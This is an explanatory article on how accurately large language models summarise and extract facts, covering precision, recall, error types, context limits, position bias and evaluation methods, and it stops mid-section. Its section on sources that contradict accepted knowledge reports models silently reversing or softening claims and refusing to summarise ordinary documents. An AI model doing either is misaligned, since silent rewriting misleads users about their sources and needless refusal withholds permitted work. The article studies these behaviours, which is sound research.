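# How reliable are large language models at summarising documents and extracting facts from them, and when is 70 to 90 percent accuracy too low for professional work?

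## What does an accuracy figure for a summary or an extracted fact measure?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text using patterns it has learned from a very large amount of writing. It can summarise a document or extract particular facts from it. Doctors use these models to condense patient records, lawyers to review contracts and transcripts, and researchers to collect data from published papers. People who test the models usually report the result as a percentage, often between 70 and 90.

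An accuracy percentage can measure different things. "90 percent accurate" might mean that nine in ten statements were right, or that the output contained nine in ten of the facts the user wanted. It might also mean that nine in ten outputs had no mistakes, which is a much harder standard. The same summary can score well on one of these measures and zero on another.

### How a document reaches the model

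Before a model processes a document, software splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts 100 tokens at about 75 English words. The context window is the number of tokens a model can work with at once, and it has to hold the instructions, the document and the answer. The largest windows are now around a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification page for that model, lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. That input limit is very roughly 690,000 words, enough for nearly any single contract or research paper.

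Anthropic's *Context windows* warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, even when the text fits inside the window. The company calls this effect context rot. The product a professional uses may also pass the model far less text than the model could take. In mid-2026, OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* stated that when a user uploads one long text document, the first 110,000 tokens (about 82,000 words) go straight to the model. The rest goes only into a search index, from which the software retrieves passages that seem relevant to the request.

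This method works for a question like "What is the HR policy for early retirement?", because the question contains the words to search for. "Summarise this file" contains almost none, and OpenAI acknowledges that the method can struggle with summaries of very large documents. Anthropic's chat product uses similar methods. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, its project folders load only the content that seems relevant, and in a long conversation the software summarises earlier messages to make room for new ones. A programmer who sends an overlong document directly to Anthropic's models gets an error message instead, which is easy to notice.

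A summary can omit a fact because the model never received it. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a test of a summary tool built into hospital record software, lists a small context window among its limitations because the window may have excluded notes that the summary needed.

### Summarisation and extraction

Summarisation means writing a shorter text that keeps what the reader needs from a source document. Extraction means finding specified facts in a document and returning them as values, such as a date, a dose or a clause.

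Extraction is easier to score than summarisation because each field usually has one right answer. *Trial Files*, an evaluation of model-written summaries of clinical trials, checked fixed fields such as sample size, comparator and primary outcome against each trial's published abstract.

Vals AI, a company that benchmarks AI products, tested four legal tools in a report of February 2025. One question asked for any text about disclaimers of warranties in a contract that had three such clauses. Each tool found only one or two. Another question asked for "most favored nation" clauses in a contract that never used the phrase. The right answer was a promise to give the client access to staff "no less favorable than what it provides any other customer". A tool can find that clause only if it can identify the legal concept without the usual phrase.

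Before anyone can score a summary, somebody has to decide what belongs in it. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026), a checklist for reporting studies of medical summarisation, notes that a summary of a radiology report must keep the site and size of each finding, while an oncology discharge summary needs the tumour's stage and the type of surgery. It argues that nobody can tell whether a model has missed something important or sensibly dropped a redundant detail without knowing the clinical purpose. Vals AI dealt with this by having law firms list the minimum facts for each summary, and it concedes that another firm might have wanted a different list.

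### Claims and the ways they fail

To score a summary, a checker has to split it into pieces that are each right or wrong. A claim is a single statement that a person or a second language model can check against the source on its own. A sentence often contains several claims. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that checks hospital summaries against the patient's record, and split the same summaries separately into 9,108 claims and 4,182 sentences.

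An unsupported claim is one that the source contradicts or does not back up. Most papers call this a hallucination, but definitions vary. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) use the word only when the correct value appears nowhere in the source. If the source has the right value and the summary gets it wrong, they call that an inaccuracy.

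An unsupported statement can also be true. In the VeriFact data, many statements in the doctors' original summaries had no backing in the notes that the checkers held. Plenty of these were presumably true, because the doctors had talked to their patients and seen notes from other wards.

A distortion is a fact that appears in the output in altered form, for example with a different severity, scope, date or degree of certainty. It is a kind of unsupported claim that is easy to miss because most of the sentence is right. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* gives the example of a patient who says "I think this is anxiety" and a summary that reads "Symptoms caused by anxiety," which presents the patient's guess as a finding. Chung and colleagues found a real case in a summary that attributed a man's intubation to worsening septic shock. He had septic shock and doctors intubated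 him, but the notes gave a procedure as the reason.

An omission is a fact in the source that the reader needs but the output leaves out. Omissions leave nothing on the page for the reader to question, and the chart-review evaluation concluded that they are harder to detect than hallucinations.

Any of these can be a critical error, meaning one that would change a decision someone makes from the output, but most are not. A doctor on Williams and colleagues' team rated every error in 100 summaries by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, for potential harm on a scale from 0 to 7. The average was 0.57, but one summary attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke when the diagnosis was a migraine.

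### One summary and three scores

In an invented case, a patient's file holds 25 facts that the next doctor needs. A model writes a summary containing 25 claims (the two numbers match only by coincidence). The file supports 23 of the claims. Twenty of those give facts the doctor needs, and the other three are true but of no use to this doctor, such as the patient's choice of hospital meals.

That leaves two wrong claims. One is a follow-up appointment that nobody arranged. The other is a blood thinner dose of 5 mg, when the dose in the file is 2.5 mg twice a day. The doctor therefore doesn't get five needed facts: the correct dose and four that the summary leaves out.

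| Measure | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | supported claims ÷ all claims in the summary | 23 ÷ 25 = 92% |
| Recall | needed facts stated correctly ÷ all needed facts | 20 ÷ 25 = 80% |
| Error-free rate | summaries with no error ÷ all summaries | 0 ÷ 1 = 0% |

Extraction uses the same formulas, with values in place of claims. Precision is the share of returned values that are correct, and recall is the share of required values that the model returned. A tool that finds one of three warranty disclaimers and returns nothing else has 100 percent precision and 33 percent recall.

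All the scores in the table are correct, so a vendor and a critic could each quote the score that suits them. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is another option, and here it is 86 percent. Scoring by sentence could give 82 percent. At VeriFact's ratio of about 2.2 claims per sentence, the 25 claims would fill about 11 sentences, and if the two wrong claims were in different sentences, 9 of the 11 would contain no wrong claims.

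The formulas for precision, recall and the error-free rate give every claim and every fact equal weight, so the results don't show that the summary got the dose wrong. If it had given the right dose but the wrong date for an old tetanus booster, and that date was also on the list of needed facts, all three figures would be the same.

One remedy is to give important facts more weight when calculating recall, as *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes. If the dose weighs ten times as much as any other fact in the example, recall drops from 80 to 59 percent when the dose is wrong, and rises to 85 percent when the booster is wrong instead. The difference now reflects what matters to the patient, although someone still has to choose the weights.

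The other option is to count dangerous errors separately. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospital paperwork, describes a pilot study of 356 notes that did this. The study found omissions in 18 percent of cases and hallucinations in 11.5 percent. It also found that 5.3 percent had an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected, a figure that can't be calculated from the other two.

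### The same confusion in published results

Evaluations differ in whether they measure precision or recall. VeriFact measured precision when it scored one sample summary at 90 percent, because the record supported 27 of the summary's 30 claims. The Vals AI report measured recall, and its best legal tool scored 77.2 percent on summarisation because the tool's summaries contained that share of 197 required elements. An invented sentence would not have lowered this score unless it contradicted one of those elements.

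Williams and colleagues reported an error-free rate, the share of summaries with no error of any kind, which was 33 percent for GPT-4. Only 10 percent of the same 100 summaries contained an inaccuracy as the study narrowly defined it, so someone could also quote them as 90 percent accurate. But 42 percent contained a hallucination and 47 percent omitted something relevant. Ranking 90, 77 and 33 against one another would be meaningless even if the tasks had been identical.

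Precision, more than the other figures, needs to be reported with a second figure, because a model can raise its precision by saying less. In the invented case, a summary with only one fact, correct and needed, would have a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 4 percent. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, measured how far this happens with recent models by having them explain strategy decisions in Formula 1 races. Santillana chose this subject because the timing data give a complete list of the facts a good explanation should cover.

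In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest precision of six leading models, at 0.89, but it made only about four claims per answer, covered 0.46 of the relevant facts and had the lowest F1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less precise, at 0.82, but it made nearly twelve claims per answer, covered 0.84 of the facts and had the highest F1. In English, grok-4.3 covered 0.84 of the facts and had the highest F1 of the six, so its terseness in Portuguese was not a fixed trait. When Santillana told five models to state every supportable fact, their average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

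The size of the effect may not carry over from race strategy to medicine, but the incentive should carry over wherever evaluators score only what a model wrote. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) notes that early methods for scoring long answers concentrated on precision and neglected recall. One likely reason is that measuring recall requires a list of the facts that should be included, and outside domains like Formula 1 someone has to write that list. *TracSum* (2025), a benchmark for medical summaries, breaks a reference summary into single facts and computes the share of them that follow from the model's summary, so this measure of recall depends on the quality of the reference.

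### Questions to ask of a published percentage

Studies often leave out information that readers need to interpret their figures. Khoruzhaya and colleagues reviewed 216 publications on medical summarisation and found that 211 did not refer to any reporting standard.

- Which unit did the evaluators count? It could be claims, sentences, fields, questions or whole documents. For extraction, Vals AI averaged over 30 questions with equal weight. One of them asked for 40 fields from each of three credit agreements, and the best tool got 61.7 percent of it right. The published scores for that question fit a total of 120 values, which would be more than half of the task's 204 separate checks, yet it made up one thirtieth of the final score.
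- Which model produced the output, and when? Williams and colleagues published in June 2025 but used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and they say themselves that newer models had appeared by then.
- Which documents did the model get? The same team excluded notes of 3,500 tokens or more, because one of their models had a window of only 4,096. They also used notes with identifying details blacked out, and the most common hallucination, with 15 cases, was the model filling in a blacked-out passage. An ordinary patient record has no such gaps to fill.
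- Who set the reference standard, meaning the answers that count as correct? In the Vals AI report it was the participating law firms. In VeriFact it was a majority vote of three clinicians, who agreed with one another on 88.5 percent of the claims in model-written summaries. When qualified people differ that often, a gap of two or three points between tools may mean very little.
- Did the evaluators count omissions? VeriFact does not, as its authors state. *Trial Files* handled them in two ways within one paper: its accuracy check marked a missing field as wrong, while its hallucination check had a "not applicable" code for fields that a summary lacked.

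## What kinds of errors do the models make, and why?

A single summary can contain omissions, inventions and distortions. Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025) tested summaries of thrombectomy reports in *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, which has examples of nearly every kind of error. In a thrombectomy, a doctor threads a catheter from the groin into an artery of the brain and removes the clot that is causing the stroke.

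The team collected 2,000 reports in German from the Charité hospital in Berlin, using 1,900 to further train seven small, freely available models and 100 to test them. A radiology resident then compared the summaries from the four best models, 400 in all, with the detailed findings, and took discrepancies to a senior colleague. These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the study is a better guide to the kinds of error than to how often a current product makes them.

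### The errors

One patient bled during the procedure, and the bleeding stopped by itself. All four models left this out and wrote that there had been no complication. This is worse than only omitting the bleeding, because a doctor who reads that there were no complications probably won't look for any, but might if the summary didn't mention them at all.

In 53 of the 100 reports, the findings contained important extra information of this sort. The models mentioned it in only 25 to 38 percent of those cases. The models had trained on the doctors' summaries, some of which were also incomplete, so they may have learned to leave such information out.

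The most common hallucination was placing the reopened artery on the left when it was on the right, or the reverse. Eminovic and colleagues found 51 such errors, 44.74 percent of all hallucinations. Among the summaries that gave a side, 70 to 79 percent had it fully right. The researchers suspect that models easily combine sides and artery names wrongly because stroke reports repeat them so often. They warn that such an error could lead to an intervention at the wrong site.

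Other distortions concerned how well the treatment had worked. Doctors grade the restored blood flow from 0 (none) to 3 (complete), and the models gave the right grade in 66 to 71 percent of the 83 cases with a reference grade. One summary described a successful procedure as unsuccessful. Three misstated the extent of the blockage, which is an error of scope. In summaries of research, the typical scope error is to present a result about the patients in one study as a general truth.

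Some details had no source. One model named two stretches of artery that were not in the findings. Another twice made up the time between the groin puncture and the return of blood flow. It also got the course of the treatment wrong in three summaries.

The models also miscounted how many times the doctor had passed the catheter through to reach the clot. The reports did not always state the number, so the models sometimes had to infer it. Gemma 2, a Google model, gave a count most often and was also wrong most often, with 23 correct out of 56 summaries. A Mistral model gave a count in only 38 summaries and was right in 29.

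A related error is taking a value from the wrong cell of a table. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) measured a similar error in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*. They gave nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download) sets of one to nine facts, each written as a subject, a relation and an object, and asked the models to put the facts into sentences. A model can get this wrong by reversing a relation, for example by writing that the buyer of a company was the seller, or by linking the right names in the wrong way.

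An LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's output) found each of these errors in at most 1.3 percent of outputs from the two largest models. The smallest models linked names wrongly in 4 to 6 percent of outputs. The two largest also left out a fact in no more than 0.5 percent of outputs. This omission rate is much lower than in the stroke summaries, partly because of model size, but also because these models had to restate everything they received, whereas a summariser has to choose what to include.

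A tool can also stop after finding the first one or two of several matching items, as the legal tools in the Vals AI test did with the warranty disclaimers. A search for a single fact can end once the fact is found, but finding the first disclaimer doesn't show that there are two more.

Newer models make up less information, at least on some tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about research papers on microbes and cancer, with no hallucinations or distortions in 75 answers. They still left out information, and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out more than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, misread some of the papers' methods, which made its appraisal of the strength of their evidence less accurate.

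*Faithful by Design* (2026) suggests the opposite. In summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, unsupported claims were the worst of six problems, with an average score of 1.55 on a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Only one person scored the 51 pairs of outputs. Both results may still be right, because a model has less room to add things when it answers a narrow question about a paper than when it writes a summary.

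### Text that never reached the model

A model may miss a fact because the product built around it passes on only part of the text, and a better model would not fix that. ChatGPT Enterprise passes on only part of long uploads, and the hospital chart-review tool may have done the same with patient charts.

*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) separates the effect of a long input from the effect of cutting text out of it. Some developers shorten an overlong document by removing its middle, because they expect models to make poor use of that part anyway. If the answer is in the removed text, the model cannot find it, though it might have found it in the full document.

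The two failures look the same in the output. One way to tell them apart is to give the model only the relevant passage. If the fact then appears in the output, the model either didn't receive the passage the first time or missed it in the longer text. If the fact is still missing or wrong, the problem is the model or the instructions. In the stroke study, two models broke off their summaries of one long report mid-sentence even though the report fitted within the models' input limit, so missing input was not the cause.

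In the experiments below, researchers controlled what went into the model, so the errors are mostly the model's own.

### Facts in the middle of a long input

In early tests with long inputs, models answered questions best when the relevant passage was near the beginning or the end. Researchers call the weaker performance on passages in the middle "lost in the middle". *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this weakness also produces unsupported claims in summaries.

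They used six collections of documents, including news stories and scientific and medical papers. For most collections, they took 100 examples of five documents or sections each. Six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, wrote the summaries. MiniCheck, a small checking model, then scored every summary sentence against every document, and the team credited each sentence to the document that supported it best. Otherwise, a summary with one perfect sentence about each of five documents would score only 20 percent for faithfulness to each document.

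In four of the six collections, sentences about the first and last documents scored higher for support than sentences about the middle ones. So models may get the middle of a file wrong as well as leave it out.

The pattern had exceptions. On the largest collection, with 100 documents and about 88,000 words per example, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were weaker in the middle but Gemini 1.5 Pro was stronger there. Wan and colleagues also had GPT-4o summarise the documents in a different order. Moving the most important ones to the middle lowered the score from 92.2 to 89.0 percent on one set of news stories and from 70.1 to 62.1 percent on a set of scientific texts, but slightly raised it on two other sets of papers. On the largest collection, the score was 84.6 percent with the most important documents at the end, 66.5 percent with them in the middle and 62.7 percent with them at the beginning.

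The scoring is the weak point because the checker, MiniCheck, had a balanced accuracy of only 63.3 percent when measured against human judgments, and guessing would give 50. A checker that poor can still reveal a pattern over hundreds of summaries, but small differences between positions don't mean much.

Position bias has mostly faded for simple look-ups. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the original kind of test with recent models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. Using 500 questions per language, they put the one document containing the answer at five different positions in a set of 20. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4. The original test found a drop of more than 20 points for GPT-3.5.

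A gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions out of 500, and some gap between the best and worst of five positions will always appear by chance. Most of the models still showed a faint U-shaped pattern, though, and DeepSeek-V4's gap in Arabic was 6.2 points. Results were more even when DeepSeek's models ran in thinking mode, in which a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Li and colleagues looked at 65 questions where thinking had helped DeepSeek-V3.2. Without thinking mode, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38 percent of them and to pick out the most relevant document in 28 percent.

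Finding one short answer among 20 documents is much easier than summarising a thousand-page file, and accuracy still varies with the position of the information in harder tests from 2026. On *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of long documents in several languages, models were least accurate in the middle when they had to find a word or a paragraph, but most did best there when they had to fill in a missing sentence. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports instead that large models usually recall the end of the input better than the beginning. In a patient's file arranged by date, the oldest history would then be most at risk of being missed.

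### The end of a long summary

Errors also depend on position in the output. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini) summarise Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Some summaries were 100 to 200 words long, and others were as long as 2,000 words.

The team broke each sentence into single facts, and a checking model scored each fact from 0 to 1 for how well the article supported it. They then cut each long summary into five equal parts. For 7,000-token articles, Llama's average score fell steadily from 0.73 in the first part to 0.62 in the last. Scores for the short summaries also fell towards the end, but by less. Mistral was the exception, scoring 0.82 in the first part and 0.85 in the last.

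These scores don't measure the share of statements that are true. GPT-4 rated Llama's long summaries 79 to 87 percent faithful overall. The important result is the decline, which Yang and colleagues also found in Llama's summaries of scientific papers, medical papers and government reports.

One of the two explanations tested was that the end of any summary holds minor points that are harder to match to the source. That can't be the whole explanation, because in news summaries written by people, support from the source dipped in the middle and recovered by the end.

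The other explanation is that as the summary grows, the model gives less weight to the source and more to the text it has already written. Attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight each earlier token has when the model produces the next one, shifted this way in most of the models. In Mistral, which had no consistent decline, the weights stayed about the same throughout. This pattern fits the explanation, but it is a correlation across only a few models. If the explanation is right, an early mistake could also lead to later ones, because the model would be building on its own text.

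Cutting the article into pieces, summarising each one and merging the results removed most of Llama's decline. The last part went from 10.3 points below the average of the others to 2.0 points below. But when Wan and colleagues tried a similar method with GPT-4o, the summaries were less faithful than those from a plain request. The two teams used different models, documents and checkers, so it's hard to say which result would hold for a current product. The decline itself also needs retesting, because all four of Yang's models are small and date from 2024.

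### Longer inputs and the temperature setting

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) reports the largest test of input length. Roig used fixed templates to turn a database of invented facts into documents, so every question had a known answer and no model could have been trained on the documents. The test covered 35 open-weight models with 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 of them with 128,000 tokens, and 11 with 200,000.

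Some questions were traps about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document lacked, so any specific answer to them was a fabrication. The table gives the lowest fabrication rate Roig got from five of the models at each length.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
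| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.2% | 16.9% | 27.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |

The median model fabricated an answer to about a quarter of the trap questions even at the shortest length. At 200,000 tokens, every model tested did so at least 10 percent of the time, but this overstates the problem because GLM 4.5, the best model at the shorter lengths, was not tested at that length. GLM 4.6 did well at 128,000 tokens but far worse at 200,000, so a good result at one length is weak evidence of how a model will perform at a longer one.

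Overall accuracy fell too, by a median of 10.4 points as inputs grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Accuracy fell most on questions that required a model to count, list or compare facts from several documents. Between the shortest and longest inputs, Qwen3 Coder 480B dropped from 93 to 61 percent on these questions, but only from 93 to 82 percent on questions about a single document. These results are probably the closest thing to a measurement of models stopping too early, although bad arithmetic can also produce a wrong total.

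A model that was good at finding facts could still invent them. Llama 3.1 70B found about 90 percent of the facts in single documents, but even at its best setting it made up answers to half of the trap questions, which were about facts that were not there. Testing a model only on facts that are in the documents will not reveal these errors.

Roig also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, and many developers use this setting for factual work. Zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60 percent of 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, but a higher setting gave fewer fabrications in 53 percent. The differences were mostly small. At 32,000 tokens, changing the temperature typically changed accuracy by about two points, while the best and worst models differed by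 more than 70.

Temperature had a larger effect on a different failure, in which the model repeats itself until it reaches the output limit. With 128,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14 percent of its answers at a temperature of zero and in 2 percent at a temperature of one. Roig's explanation is that at a temperature of zero the model always picks the most probable token, so it cannot leave a loop once repetition becomes the most probable continuation.

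These results cover only English question answering with open-weight models available at the end of 2025, not the commercial models that most professionals use. Longer inputs also contained more documents, so the decline may come partly from the larger number of similar facts that a model could confuse with the right one.

### Recall from training

Information from a model's training text can also end up in its summaries. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries of 25 classic books based on training knowledge with summaries based on the books' text. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised every book five times from the title and author alone, and five times from the full text with an instruction not to use prior knowledge.

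The same two models then judged which summary in each pair was more complete. Each book had five summaries of each kind, which made 25 pairs. Its score could range from −25, if the summary from the full text did better in every pair, to 25, if the summary from recall always did. On average, summaries from the full text did better for both models. But Gemini's summaries from recall scored between 19 and 25 for *The Divine Comedy* and *Hamlet*. Summaries from recall also did better in many of the comparisons for *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*.

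This result is strange, because a model given the whole book should not do worse than one given only the title. Some of Gemini's summaries of *The Divine Comedy* from the full text were incomplete, even though the model had not reached its output limit. Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a tendency to summarise chapter by chapter, since the poem has so many chapters. The judges assessed only completeness, so the study doesn't show which summaries had more errors.

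It also does not show how often a summary includes material the model recalled from training when the model has the text. But the possibility matters when comparing tools. A tool that does well on famous judgments or well-known papers, which are probably in its training text, may do worse on private documents such as a client's contract, which should not be.

Kochelka and colleagues directly observed a model's recall overriding its input. They replaced names, places and dates in facts about Czech and Slovak history and culture with false ones. In one case, the input gave 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, but Llama 4 Scout wrote the true date, 1620, despite an instruction to preserve every value exactly.

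Cases like this were rare. Across the nine models, faithfulness on a 1-to-5 scale was only 0.05 lower for false facts than for true ones. A DeepSeek model scoring the same outputs put the drop at 0.18, but it agreed with human raters much less than the main LLM judge did. Many of the facts were obscure, so the training data may often have contained nothing that contradicted the false ones.

### Sources that contradict the training

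The effect is much larger when a document makes a claim that is plainly false or socially sensitive. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents averaging 264 words. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which agreed with accepted knowledge in one and contradicted it in the other. Both presented the claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. A faithful summary would report the claim as written, with or without a separate note that it is false.

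When asked directly for a summary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful to 66.7 percent of the documents that contradicted accepted knowledge, compared with 99 percent of the matching documents that did not. All 22 model versions tested were less faithful to the contradicting documents, and Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap. Within a model family, larger versions tended to have larger gaps.

Claude's 66.7 percent faithfulness figure applies to documents written to be false or offensive while sounding authoritative, and it counts refusals as failures, so the remaining third is not all silent rewriting. On the safety-related documents, which covered subjects such as health misinformation and social bias, Claude refused 46.6 percent of the time and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3 percent. A version of Tulu 3, an open model, silently reversed 46.9 percent of the claims in the same group, which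 is far more dangerous because a user will notice a refusal but may miss a reversed claim. On matters of opinion, every model was faithful at least 86.6 percent of the time.

Professionals sometimes have to record false claims as they were stated, such as a patient's mistaken belief about a drug or a discredited expert's conclusion in a case file. Zahraei and colleagues also tested models on 328 real posts containing health misinformation. When asked directly for a summary, seven models were unfaithful to between 37 and 46 percent of the posts. Mostly they softened the claim, and only two of 4,592 outputs reversed it without saying so. The posts were not paired with true versions for comparison, so some of these errors may have had nothing to do with the claims being false.

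Reasoning helped models find facts in the middle of an input, but it made this problem worse for some of them. When told to reason before summarising, Claude was faithful to only 10.3 percent of the contradicting documents and often described them as satire or fiction. Claude's gap grew to 45.4 points when the prompt asked for extraction instead of a summary and told it to copy out the conclusion almost word for word.

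Much of the cause seems to lie in the later stages of training, when developers teach a model which answers people prefer and which requests to refuse. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, the gap grew from 4.2 to 31.2 points after the model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The team then trained a smaller model and changed the pairs so that the faithful summary was the preferred one, which cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

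Users can add an instruction to report the source faithfully. This improved faithfulness in most of the fifteen models, in some by more than 17 points, but reduced it in five. Without the instruction, Gemma 3 12B often reported a false claim accurately and then added a separate disclaimer, which counted as faithful. The instruction banned added opinions or judgments, including disclaimers, and the model's faithfulness on documents about social bias and similar subjects fell by 26.3 points.

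## How are errors counted, and what do general tests report?

A published error rate includes only the errors that a person or a program has found. Finding them takes several steps, and a different choice at any step can change the rate by more than the difference between two competing models.

### Scoring a summary claim by claim

Suppose a model's summary of a long lease includes the sentence "The tenant can leave after two years with three months' notice and pays no penalty."

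The checker first splits the sentence into four claims: the tenant can end the lease early, can do so after two years, must give three months' notice, and pays no penalty. Each claim has to make sense by itself, so the checker replaces words like "she" or "the drug" with the names they stand for.

The next step is to find evidence for or against each claim. A person can read all of a two-page letter, but for a long document, software usually retrieves the passages closest in meaning to the claim, and it can miss the relevant one. Clause 14 of the lease confirms the two years and the three months, but the penalty of one month's rent is in a schedule forty pages later. A checker who sees only clause 14 would mark "pays no penalty" as unmentioned, when the lease contradicts it.

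The checker then labels each claim, usually as supported by the source, contradicted by it or not mentioned in it. Some claims don't fit neatly. If the lease requires three months' written notice, a summary that says "three months' notice" could be judged correct or incomplete. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 750 summaries that people have checked for errors, adds two labels for such cases. "Questionable" covers claims on which reasonable people might differ. "Benign" covers information that isn't in the source but that a reader would accept because it is common knowledge or follows logically.

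The last step is to combine the verdicts. Three of the four claims about the lease are right, so the sentence has a precision of 75 percent. Many tests instead fail the whole summary if even one claim is unsupported.

Splitting a summary into claims before checking it takes time, but it seems to help. When GPT-4o judged the FaithBench summaries whole, its balanced accuracy was 56 percent. RAGAS, a tool that splits each summary first, reached 62 percent with the same model. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad summaries correctly flagged and the share of good ones correctly passed, so random guessing gets 50 percent. Both methods scored low because Bao and colleagues deliberately collected hard cases.

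### People, detectors, LLM judges and checklists

Expert review is the standard for judging the other methods, but it is too slow to repeat for every new model. *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert, 2026) reports a study at Ghent University Hospital in which 31 clinicians checked summaries of 30 discharge letters. Each clinician answered 94 yes-or-no questions per summary, which comes to more than 87,000 answers to test one model with one prompt.

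A trained detector is a model built specifically to detect hallucinations. The best known is HHEM, from Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations. HHEM compares a summary with its source and gives it a score between 0 and 1. Vectara counts any score below 0.5 as a hallucination. The score covers the whole summary, so it doesn't show which sentence is wrong.

HHEM can score thousands of summaries cheaply and applies the same test to every model. On FaithBench, though, the commercial version had a balanced accuracy of only 55 percent, and most other detectors were also close to 50. Bao and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara, had chosen summaries on which popular detectors, including an open version of HHEM, disagreed. That makes the test unusually hard for those detectors, and they would do better on ordinary summaries. It is more worrying that,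 for nine of the thirteen detectors in the error analysis, more than 70 percent of the mistakes involved passing a summary with a clear, unwanted hallucination.

An LLM judge needs only a prompt that explains what to look for, with no special training. Reasoning models were somewhat better judges on FaithBench. With the same simple prompt, o1-mini scored 61 percent and GPT-4o scored 56 percent. Every OpenAI model in the test scored lower with a more elaborate prompt that told it to reason step by step. Bao and colleagues suspect that the judges hallucinated while reasoning and that this led them to wrong judgments.

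Small models can be very poor judges of summaries. In *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025) tested two that a hospital could run on its own computers. Each caught two of the nine hallucinations that physicians had found in the summaries. One judge, a Qwen model, also rated summaries by a larger Qwen model more highly than the other judge did. The team also tested older automatic scores, which mostly count the words that a summary shares with a reference summary. Those scores correlated weakly with the physicians' ratings, which isn't surprising, since "no bleeding" and "bleeding" differ by only one word.

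*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes FaithJudge, which adds examples of hallucinations that people have already marked to the judge's prompt. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, or answering from retrieved passages.) The paper reports that this substantially improved detection. The examples include errors that other models made on the same source, so they show the judge where that text has misled models. Because people must first mark errors for each source, the method suits a fixed benchmark but is of little use for new documents, such as a contract that has just arrived.

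Checklists start from the facts that should be in the output, so they can reveal omissions, but only of facts that somebody thought to list. GAVEL, a test of legal case summaries, uses a checklist. So does the image part of Google's FACTS benchmark, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025). For each question about a picture, people listed the essential facts, and an LLM judge checked whether the answer covered them and whether it contradicted anything. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than GPT-5 on coverage (67.7 against 59.9 percent), but more of GPT-5's answers were free of contradictions (64.7 against 58.8 percent). A detector such as HHEM would measure only something like the contradiction score.

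### How far people disagree

All these automatic methods get their own accuracy figures from comparison with human verdicts, so errors in the human verdicts carry over.

The Ghent clinicians answered 33 questions about the content of each summary, such as whether the admission date was right. On a typical question, 84 percent of them gave the majority answer, compared with 69 percent for medication.

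Raw agreement is flattering when most answers are "yes", because people who answer "yes" by habit will agree often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

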